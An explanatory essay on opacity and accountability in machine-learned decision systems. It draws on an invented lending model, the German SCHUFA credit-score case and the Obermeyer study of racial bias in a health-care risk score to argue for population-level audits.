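# Opacity, Transparency and Explainability in Machine Learning, and the Case for Algorithmic Accountability

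## Automated decisions and the people who must answer for them

Companies and public agencies now use computers to make many decisions that people used to make, such as whose tax return to inspect, which air travellers to search, and whom to give a loan or visa. Some of these computers follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others apply a learned model, a decision rule that a computer produced by fitting adjustable numbers to past examples. Either kind of rule is only one part of a decision system, which also includes the software, data, staff and procedures that turn a score into a decision. The company or agency that runs the system is its operator, and the people it makes decisions about are its decision subjects. When a refused applicant asks why, an operator can at least point to the relevant line in a set of hand-written rules, but a learned model has no such line.

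### How training produces a rule

Take a small, invented lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay. It asks them two yes/no questions: whether they have a high income, and whether they have lived for a long time at one address. From its files it pulls 400 old loans, 100 for each of the four possible pairs of answers, and marks every loan 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. These are the examples. The model is a formula with four adjustable numbers, *a* to *d*:

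score = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × address + *d* × income × address

where "income" and "address" stand for 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Training starts from arbitrary values, say four zeros. The program scores one past borrower, compares the score with what that borrower did, and nudges the numbers in whichever direction shrinks the error. It goes through all 400 loans in this way, many times over, until further nudges no longer help. Suppose that 20 of the 100 borrowers with neither advantage repaid, 50 of those with only a high income, 30 of those with only a long residence, and 90 of those with both. The four numbers then settle at about 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and the formula gives back the repayment rate of each group. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

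| High income | Long residence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.5 | approve |
| no | yes | 0.3 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

A high income alone adds 0.3 to the score and a long residence alone adds 0.1, but the two together add 0.7. The bonus for the combination came from the files, and nobody at the lender chose it.

Suppose a regulator demands the source code. It will find the formula with four blanks and the instructions to nudge and repeat, but not the score of 0.9. If 60 of the long residents without a high income had repaid, instead of 30, the same code would have produced a score of 0.6 for that group, and the lender would be approving people it now refuses. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the point about machine learning in general that the code exposes the learning method but not the rule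 the method drew from the data. To see the rule, the regulator also needs the trained numbers.

Anyone who had all four of this lender's trained numbers could work out every possible decision in a minute. Real models have thousands to billions of such numbers, and a person who has them all may still be unable to say why the model turned down a particular applicant. This difficulty is one source of opacity, the condition in which someone with an interest in a decision cannot find out how the operator reached it. Secrecy is another source.

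Even when nobody writes a decision rule directly, it results from people's choices. The lender chose the old loans, the two questions and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would have refused every high earner who had recently moved. Kroll and colleagues say that people orchestrate the making of the rule even though they do not supply the rule itself. They add that deploying an uninterpretable system when the operator could have deployed an interpretable one is itself a design decision. There is therefore always someone to ask about the rule, but that person may not have to answer.

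### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In political talk, "accountability" often means little more than decent conduct. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the government of the European Union, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that has since become common in writing about algorithms. It defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, supervisory agency or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

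Under this definition, a lender that posts its model on its website is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to examine the model and the lender need not answer anyone who does. Bovens therefore treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. He also requires that consequences be possible, whether or not they ever follow. If a banking regulator can ask about refusals but nothing can happen after a bad answer, the lender is only supplying information. The consequences need not come from the forum that asked the questions. An ombudsman without power to punish, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it.

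The definition of accountability has to be filled in for each case. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, list four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The "to whom" causes much misunderstanding. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites a finding that the World Bank is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics were both right, because they were talking about accountability to different groups. Similarly, a lender can give its shareholders a full account of its model every quarter while owing no account to the applicants it rejects.

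The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its principles for AI, distinguishes accountability, responsibility and liability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability concerns the adverse legal consequences of what an actor did or failed to do. Suppose a data firm sold the lender records that wrongly mark some loans as unpaid, and the model trained on them refuses good applicants. The data firm is responsible for the error in the causal sense. The lender is accountable, because the regulator will call on it to explain the refusals and put them right. Whether either of them owes the applicants money is a question of liability, which depends on statutes and contracts.

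Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. On one prominent view, which Lechterman traces to Gary Watson, it makes sense to demand an account only from someone who is responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, held in 1996 that responsibility is sufficient for accountability but not necessary, since people answer for what their subordinates, pets and machines do. She described four barriers to accountability that computers create, and Cooper and colleagues find all four in machine learning: many hands contribute to a system, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and firms own software while disclaiming liability for it. If a regulator first had to establish whose fault a refusal was, an operator could use any of these barriers to avoid answering for it.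 The definition used from here on therefore follows Nissenbaum in not requiring responsibility. Accountability is an operator's duty to answer for the system's decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences, whoever made the mistake.

Accountability is still a limited notion. In Lechterman's account, it mainly serves to verify compliance with standards that people have already settled, and no theory of accountability can supply those standards. Even if the lender answered every question about its cut-off fully and honestly, the cut-off could still be unjust.

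### Audits and auditors

A body that judges an operator needs facts, and since it can hardly take the operator's word for all of them, an audit is one way to get them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. Independent means that the assessors are not the team that engineered the system. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The lender's own data scientists are evaluating the model when they measure how often it predicts repayment correctly. An audit would have someone outside their team check the model's refusals against the law on credit discrimination, so that somebody can act on the result.

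Many AI audits fall short of a formal audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI as a component of a larger system, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that adherence to a set standard was similarly weak. It concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

An auditor is anyone other than the operator's own developers who examines a system against a stated standard. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classifies audits as first-party (internal), second-party (commissioned) or third-party (outside), depending on how closely the auditor is tied to the operator.

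Internal auditors are employees of the operator. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out an arrangement for AI developers in which internal auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some protection from the managers whose work they check. They have better access than anyone else, and their findings can change an operator's plans. Amazon abandoned a planned hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But operators seldom publish such findings, and according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

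Commissioned auditors work under contract to the operator. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. When pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of its own commissioned audit and for requiring a non-disclosure agreement to read the final report. The remedies that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for auditors of the leading AI companies are well suited to these problems. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and anyone moving between the industry and audit work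 would have to observe a cooling-off period first.

Outside auditors, such as journalists, academics, civil society groups and some public bodies, have no contract with the operator. In the best-known case, the investigative news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial score for defendants' risk of reoffending in 2016 and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Nobody can accuse outside auditors of serving a client, but Birhane and colleagues report that they struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation and are exposed to retaliation by the companies they study.

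Readers should check how each work defines its terms. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including the hired firms that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, calls "independent auditors".

### From data processing to "Accountable Algorithms"

Lawyers were asking for oversight of automated decisions well before machine learning became common. Schwartz (1992), in *Data Processing and Government Administration*, studied how American agencies used computers in administering welfare for poor families with children and in enforcing child support. He concluded that a data protection law should make processing systems transparent, give the people concerned limited rights, and create independent government monitoring.

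By 2008 computers were deciding claims as well as storing them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that in automated agencies code, not the official rules, determines the outcome, because programmers inevitably alter the rules when they translate them into software, and neither the public nor the courts can review the changes. Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and it has traditionally relied largely on the affected person to contest a decision. Citron thought that automation makes this approach partly useless and proposed replacing some of it with an inquisitorial kind of quality control, in which checkers look for errors without waiting for a complaint. The software Citron had in mind distorted written rules, so a checker could in principle compare the code with the regulation, but a learned model has no regulation to compare it with.

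Scholars next examined private scoring. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) asked that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy and that individuals get a meaningful chance to challenge their scores. A year later, Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* drew wider public attention to the secrecy of the algorithms used in credit, search and finance. A black box, in this sense, is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden.

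"Accountable Algorithms" followed, written by seven authors from computer science, law and policy, most of them with ties to Princeton. Kroll and colleagues posted a short summary on 31 March 2016, just before a conference at Yale Law School. A full draft is dated 19 November 2016, and the article appeared in February 2017 in volume 165 of the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. Some later works, including Lechterman's, cite it as 2016.

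Kroll and colleagues argue that transparency, the usual demand, is the wrong goal. Disclosing source code is often not sufficient to show that a process was fair, because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and because disclosure does not prove that the operator used the disclosed rule in a given case. It is often unnecessary too, because techniques from computer science let an operator prove particular facts about a system while keeping the rest secret. It can also do harm by exposing private data or showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit. Kroll and colleagues instead want operators to design systems from the start so that overseers and the public can verify stated properties. The first of these is procedural regularity, meaning that the operator decided every case under the same rule, fixed in advance. They contrast this approach with the demand for transparency,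 which they call the dominant position in the legal literature. That description is a little unfair to earlier writers, because Schwartz had wanted independent monitoring as well as transparency, and Citron and Pasquale had wanted regulators to test systems. Kroll and colleagues' new claim was that an overseer could check a secret rule without seeing it. They also acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. A lender could prove that it held every applicant to the same cut-off, but the regulator would still have to decide whether that cut-off was acceptable.

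## Opacity and its three sources

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people may not understand a decision system, and much later writing on opacity starts from her distinction. The operator may be keeping the system secret, the observer may lack the skill to read it, or the model may be so large, and work so unlike human reasoning, that even skilled people with full access cannot follow it. An applicant, a regulator and a programmer can therefore fail to understand the same system for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

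### Secrecy, skill and scale

When an operator keeps a system secret, outsiders may not know which data it uses or how it combines them, and sometimes they do not know that a computer made the decision at all. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a commentary on Burrell's paper, gives two motives for this secrecy. Companies do not want competitors to copy a valuable system, and both companies and governments fear that people who know the rule will manipulate their data to get a better result. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, people can choose to end it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests laws that would push operators towards open-source systems, but notes that strong corporate and government interests are an obstacle. A milder remedy is to show the system only to auditors who act for the public, much as regulators examine new medicines.

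Even if the operator publishes everything, most people cannot read the code. It is more exact and formal than ordinary language, and few applicants, judges or journalists have learned to follow it. Burrell's remedies are wider education in programming and specialist journalists who can explain code to the public. *The Tyranny of Data?* adds independent experts who advise the people affected by a decision. That seems more practical, since someone refused a mortgage does not have time to learn programming before the appeal deadline.

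Scale makes models opaque even to experts, including the developers. Training may draw on billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, and in Burrell's words the computer builds its representation "without regard for human comprehension". One remedy is to use a simpler model, though it may be less accurate. Another is to keep machine learning out of certain critical decisions. A third is to test the model's results, for example for discrimination, instead of trying to understand its workings.

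The boundary between skill and scale is not sharp. Large teams write big software systems over many years, often by patching together older code, and even an experienced programmer can get lost in a system that contains no learned model. Burrell makes a stronger claim about learned models, which she thinks would be hard to follow even if the code around them were short and tidy. She examined two small ones to show why.

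### Inside two small models

Burrell's first example was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. Here the inputs were the pixels of a small image. They fed a "hidden" layer of units, which fed the outputs for the ten digits. Each hidden unit has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a picture, with dark areas where ink affects the unit most.

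Burrell found no sign in the pictures that the hidden units had divided the work into subtasks a person might describe, such as looking for the two closed loops of an 8 or the horizontal bar and diagonal of a 7. The network did its job, but the pictures showed only which parts of the image each unit responded to, not what the unit was for. She traced this to the reason people use machine learning. They turn to it for problems where they cannot write down a good explicit rule, so they have little reason to expect that training will produce one.

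Her other example, a spam filter, was easier to interpret. It treated an email as a "bag of words", recording which words from a fixed list occurred in the message and ignoring their order. It then added up the weights of those words and marked the message as spam if the total was high enough. Anyone can sort such weights by size to see which words count most towards spam. The words "our", "click" and "guarantee" were near the top of Burrell's list.

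With that list, a programmer can explain a particular verdict completely, but the explanation doesn't match how people recognise spam. They recognise it by type, such as a stranger's letter about moving a fortune abroad, a fake message from a bank or an advertisement for Viagra. The filter had no such categories, and nobody would call a message fraudulent because it contained the word "our". That word's weight also means little alone, because training fitted all the weights together and a different word list would have changed it.

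The two examples support slightly different conclusions. The digit reader is hard to interpret because its units combine many inputs in ways that match no human concept. The filter is about as simple as a learned model can be, and anyone can inspect its arithmetic, but most people would still not accept the sum as a reason. Replacing a complicated model with a simple one therefore makes the calculation readable but doesn't guarantee that the result will make sense. Both models were also small enough for classroom use, and researchers have since made progress in interpreting parts of much larger networks.

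### Hard cases

If a developer publishes a model with billions of weights, the weights are no longer secret, though the training data may still be private. Education does not help much with the opacity that remains. Reading a single billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would still not know what they do together. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar point against treating human limits as mere "illiteracy", because some people are competent to understand how a model works in principle, but it has too many weights and connections for them to examine in practice. On this view, opacity depends on both the system and its user. The same published model might be opaque to a loan applicant who lacks training and to an engineer who would need several lifetimes to examine it.

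A scorecard, by contrast, awards points for each answer and adds them up, so a clerk could apply it by hand. But if the lender keeps the points secret, the applicant knows no more than if the lender had used a large neural network. Disclosing the points should fully solve this problem, and the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which according to PwC Legal holds data on more than 68 million people, has come close to doing so.

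In October 2023 the German credit bureau SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed to companies about him over the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in response to enquiries from the same bank, and that the letter contained no explanation of the difference. He sued. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court, partly because that court had not established whether the scores had significantly affected him. But it held that when a score amounts to an automated decision, a list of data types with grades from "++" to "–" is not enough. The bureau must also explain how it arrives at the grades and weights them against each other, and it cannot refuse merely by invoking trade secrecy, although it does not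 have to hand over a complex formula.

By then SCHUFA had voluntarily published a scoring formula. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that, according to PwC Legal, uses 12 factors, compared with about 250 data attributes in the old model. SCHUFA says consumers can work through the formula themselves without statistical knowledge. The bureau probably had to simplify the score as well as disclose it, because publishing a formula with 250 inputs would have ended the secrecy without helping most readers understand it.

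People could recalculate their scores but still complained. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected cases in which ratings had dropped from "very good" to "good" or "acceptable" although the person's finances had not changed, and one consumer called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These people wanted to know why the bureau had chosen a formula that rated them lower, and they could not learn that by recalculating their scores.

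Some of SCHUFA's scoring also remained secret. According to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA continued to run other models beside the new one, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA has said that around 25 per cent of its industry-score customers use the published score, and that it expected about 50 per cent to do so by the end of 2026. An applicant who understands the public formula can therefore still be refused on the basis of a different one.

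In the same market, an operator may not understand what it bought. A bank that buys a score sees a number and perhaps a grade, but not the formula, and it may have nobody who could assess the formula. Blasek (2025) diagrammed the result for the applicant. The bank refuses credit because of the score but gives no information about it, and the bureau explains only in general terms how it makes scores. The bureau does not know how much weight the bank gave the score. The Federal Court of Justice recognised that none of the three parties holds all the information, and shifted part of the burden of proof. If the applicant shows that the bureau sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision came at about the same time, judges will presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau can cast doubt on that presumption.

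Burrell's division fits this case less well, because it is easiest to picture with an operator who understands the system and a public that does not. Here the vendor's secrecy also keeps the operator from seeing how the system works, and the operator may lack the skill to understand the vendor's files even after gaining access to them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts Burrell's scheme to the oversight of AI and relocates the problem of skill to the gap between what specialists know and what the reviewing institution can check. A bank or a ministry can close some of that gap, which teaching schoolchildren to program will not close, by hiring people who can judge a model before it signs the contract and by refusing to buy without the documents they need. With this change to the scheme, the three sources still cover the case, provided one asks separately what each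 party cannot see and why.

### Kroll's objection

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that some systems are opaque by nature, calling it a category error. He argues that people who declare a system incomprehensible should look at the humans who built it for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use, rather than at its machinery. Those humans must have had some grounds for the decision, and an outsider can ask for them.

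He describes two ways to understand a system without following its inner workings, and borrows their names from logic. An intensional definition of a set gives a rule for membership, while an extensional definition lists the members. Intensional understanding of a software system comes from its design: its purpose, the requirements its designers set, the alternatives they rejected, and how they tested it. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes in use. ProPublica's analysis of reoffending scores was extensional, since the reporters had no access to the formula.

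Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to say why a system showed a particular advertisement to a particular person at a particular moment. Companies still spend heavily on such systems because they measure clicks and revenue and are satisfied with the results. They therefore understand their systems well enough for their own purposes, and if they cannot explain a single advertisement, Kroll attributes that to a design choice they made. He concludes that these systems seem impenetrable to outsiders because of the power their controllers have over the people affected. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) would class this as only "shallow" opacity, which it distinguishes from opacity that comes from the method of processing. Kroll attributes both kinds to the controllers. In a footnote responding to Burrell, he argues that complexity is also a choice, and that aviation systems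 are complex but still come with robust guarantees of safety or performance.

This is a convincing reply to an operator that uses opacity as an excuse. A lender that says "nobody can know why the model refused her" has not explained why it chose the model, what error rate it considered acceptable, or whether it checked for discrimination. It can answer these questions without interpreting the model's weights. If it has no answers, Kroll calls using the system anyway "malpractice". He admits that a mistake alone is not malpractice, and that in 2018 hardly anyone had worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible conduct.

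The aviation comparison is weaker because engineers can state in advance that when the pilot moves a control, a certain part of the wing must move. Nobody could say as exactly what makes a scribble a 3, so Burrell's digit reader had to learn from examples. Its developers could promise a low error rate on digits like those in the test, which would be useful but would not show how the network had read any one digit.

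Kroll concedes much of this. Although he maintains in his abstract that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, he later writes that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at that level, and that not all systems are easy to analyse. He adds that it may often be unnecessary to understand them so closely, since nobody understands the exact mechanism of human decisions either. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) usefully distinguishes "accidental" opacity, which comes from avoidable conditions such as secrecy and poor documentation, from "per se" opacity, which remains when experts have full access to a complex model and still cannot follow its logic. An example of the second kind is a network that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays for reasons its own developers cannot interpret. Kroll can fairly blame an operator for choosing such a model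 when a simpler one would have done, but the model is still opaque, and the choice may even have been right if the complex model is more accurate.

A refused applicant can learn from design documents what the lender was trying to predict, and from test results how often it is wrong about people like her, but neither gives the reason for her own refusal. The position under the German judgment is almost the reverse. A person significantly affected by a score can demand to know how the bureau weighted the data, but the EU's data protection regulation gives no right to an account of the scoring model's scientific soundness, the kind of evidence Kroll most wants operators to produce.

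## The argument from opacity to audit

The usual case for auditing opaque decision systems starts with an applicant who cannot learn why a system rejected her. She may still want someone to check that system.

1. Automated decisions affect people's rights and prospects.
2. Whoever makes such decisions must be open to challenge.
3. A challenge needs evidence of how the decisions come about.
4. Opacity denies that evidence to decision subjects, and often to operators as well.
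5. Some faults, such as unequal treatment of groups, do not show in any single case.

Therefore someone with access and skill must examine the system as a whole.

### From a refusal to a challenge

The premise about rights and prospects limits the argument to decisions that matter. Kroll and colleagues mention systems that purge voter rolls, award financial aid and select neighbourhoods for police attention. Zittrain's chapter *Intellectual Debt* (2022) is about the risks of relying on answers nobody can explain, but at the low-stakes extreme he does not object to people enjoying a machine-learned pizza recipe with no theory behind it.

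The demand that decision-makers be open to challenge is strongest for public bodies, whose decisions courts can usually review. A private lender owes applicants only what credit and discrimination statutes require. Beyond these legal duties, the premise is a moral claim that nobody should be able to deny people a home or a job without having to answer their objections, and someone who rejects that claim has no reason to accept the conclusion.

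A challenge needs evidence. Suppose the invented lender from the first section misreads the file of a high earner with a long residence and records her income as low. Her score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the lender refuses her. If she learns that income counted and what her file says about it, she can correct the error. Otherwise she can only say that the decision seems wrong.

Operators may lack evidence too. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported on a 2024 survey of hospitals, which the chief information officer usually answered. Of the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models, 74 per cent had checked at least some of them for bias, and 57 per cent had checked all or most. Another 21 per cent did not know whether anyone had checked. Four in five of the 1,587 used models from the company that supplied their patient records software, so many relied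 on tools they had not built.

### A fault in no patient's file

Someone who has all the evidence about her own case can still miss a fault in the rule. Kroll and colleagues point out that people can examine nondiscrimination only by looking across individuals. They add that having each person audit her own decision cannot deal with departures from the rule in her favour, since she has no reason to complain.

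*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a fault of this kind. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The study did not name the vendor of the tool it examined, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited *The Wall Street Journal* in identifying the vendor as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

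The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, which means the score did not track need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed Black patients to be in worse health.

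Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much this mattered. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict what a patient would cost in the following year, and it did that about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Cost was therefore a worse proxy for need for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest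 several reasons Black patients received less care, including poverty, distance from services, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

A Black patient who was left out of the programme could therefore have obtained her whole file and found nothing wrong with it. Her data would have been correct, the software would have processed them as designed, and the cost forecast might have been exactly right. Only a comparison of thousands of patients, using health records that the score did not use, could reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues could also explain it because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the target its makers had chosen, information that outside researchers seldom get.

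They then trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
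| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models perform similarly on the usual measures, but the choice of target nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients among those with the highest scores. Doctors had the final say on many patients but did little to correct the imbalance. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

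The main study covered one hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined cost and health cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. A count of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, but it probably understates the gap, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

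### What has happened since

The case has become a standard test for researchers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) used it to study how a model's inputs, as well as its target, affect which patients it selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used it to test a method for spotting a biased target early, and found that 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available, were enough. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Hoch, 2025) described a procedure for checking and redesigning such models that an academic medical centre had applied to its own.

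The same weakness affects a much larger public system. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers to cover many of its members, using a formula based on past spending. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), spending is lower for some groups because they have less access to doctors and more undiagnosed illness, so the formula can perpetuate the gap. Researchers used the claims of more than 4.3 million members from 2017 to 2020 to test two remedies. One changed the formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met a set target, and the other adjusted the payments after the formula had set them. This was more a test of redesigns than an audit, because the researchers did not judge the formula against a standard its operator had to meet. But they too needed records from a whole population, since one member's payment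 cannot show that a group receives too little.

A 2024 US federal rule forbids health providers to discriminate through the tools they use to support care decisions. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported in 2025 that providers had until 1 May to comply, which included making reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, but that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. A court later struck out some provisions of the rule, but the rest remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

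On 23 July 2026, the US health department, HHS, ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI, the statute against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it, and the cost-based score fits that description. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. If an auditor made the same discovery about the score today, HHS would need that additional evidence to act under Title VI.

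### Human deciders are opaque too

Critics of the demand for transparency argue that it holds machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan, and afterwards sincerely give a different reason. People are often mistaken about their own motives, and training does not prevent this. Research suggests, for example, that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. Yet nobody asks to inspect the loan officer's brain, and an appeal body is normally satisfied with a few sentences of reasons. In 2018, by contrast, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence held that no system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it could fully explain its decisions. The critics object that this rule would exclude systems that make better decisions than people, even though people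 cannot fully explain their decisions either.

This objection bears on the premise that a challenge needs evidence of how decisions are made. It succeeds if "how" means the inner workings of the decider, because most human decisions would then also be beyond challenge. But the argument for audit does not need that reading. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's results with patients' health, without having to follow its arithmetic, and they applied a similar comparison to the doctors' enrolment choices.

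There are also reasons to ask more of software than of people in some respects. An operator can state a program's purpose in advance and let others check afterwards whether the program kept to it, and Kroll and colleagues think this could make automated decisions easier to govern than human ones. Software can also spread a mistake more widely. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles, and another officer may decide differently, but a flawed score repeats the same mistake for the people scored at every hospital or bank that buys it.

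### Is proven accuracy enough?

Medicine offers a more direct challenge to the demand for evidence about how a system decides. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil states that its mechanism is unknown. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but according to Zittrain, nobody explained how it works until 1995. Patients who took it before then were not being unreasonable. If trials can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown, a good record of correct predictions might justify using an opaque model.

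The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports examining decision systems. Regulators require manufacturers to show that a drug works through trials on many patients. These trials examine the drug's effects across a population, much as the argument concludes we should do for decision systems. Models often go into use without such trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians who used it routinely had not recognised this because they see alerts one patient at a time.

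An operator also has to state what the model predicts accurately. The care algorithm predicted costs well, but Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that, given the gap in spending, any accurate prediction of costs must be racially biased as a measure of health. A drug trial could go wrong in the same way if it measured something convenient, such as a laboratory value, that improved while patients got no better.

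Zittrain adds that a system's good record is evidence only about conditions like those of the past. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Systems that work well alone can also produce bad results together. In 2011 one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a textbook about flies at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, while the rival charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's price. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, so an examiner who looked at either one alone might have passed it. The "system as a whole" may therefore have to include the other systems it interacts with.

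### Agency and readable models

Some people would object to an opaque decision even if its accuracy were beyond doubt. They worry about agency, a person's ability to direct her own life for reasons she can assess. Someone who does not understand why a system recommends or refuses something cannot tell when it has gone wrong, what to change, or whom to blame. Ferreira sets out this worry in *Inscrutable processes*, then argues that it proves less than it seems to. People constantly follow guidance they could not justify themselves. A child who stays away from the stove because her parents said so avoids burns without understanding heat, and adults rely on doctors similarly. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and holds that it lets people achieve more than they could alone.

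That defence works best for advice people take in pursuit of their own ends. The refused applicant is not following advice, and the lender's purpose is not hers. Ferreira also assumes that the process serves its purpose and that the purpose is justified, and says that the way to judge an inscrutable process is by its outcomes. The hospital that relied on the cost score had good reason to divide the labour this way, but the score was not directing help to the sickest patients. Ferreira denies that somebody must always scrutinise such a process, noting that politicians make important decisions behind closed doors. That example shows that unexamined processes can have real authority, but hardly that the people subject to them should be satisfied. If outcomes are the only test, someone has to collect and compare them.

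A last objection is that lawmakers could remove opacity by requiring operators to use only models that people can read. This would help an applicant check her own score, but it would not reveal unequal treatment of groups. The fault in the care algorithm came from its target, which was costs, and a ten-line scorecard with the same target would have had the same fault. People can now recalculate their SCHUFA scores, but they still cannot tell from the formula whether it underrates some group of reliable borrowers.

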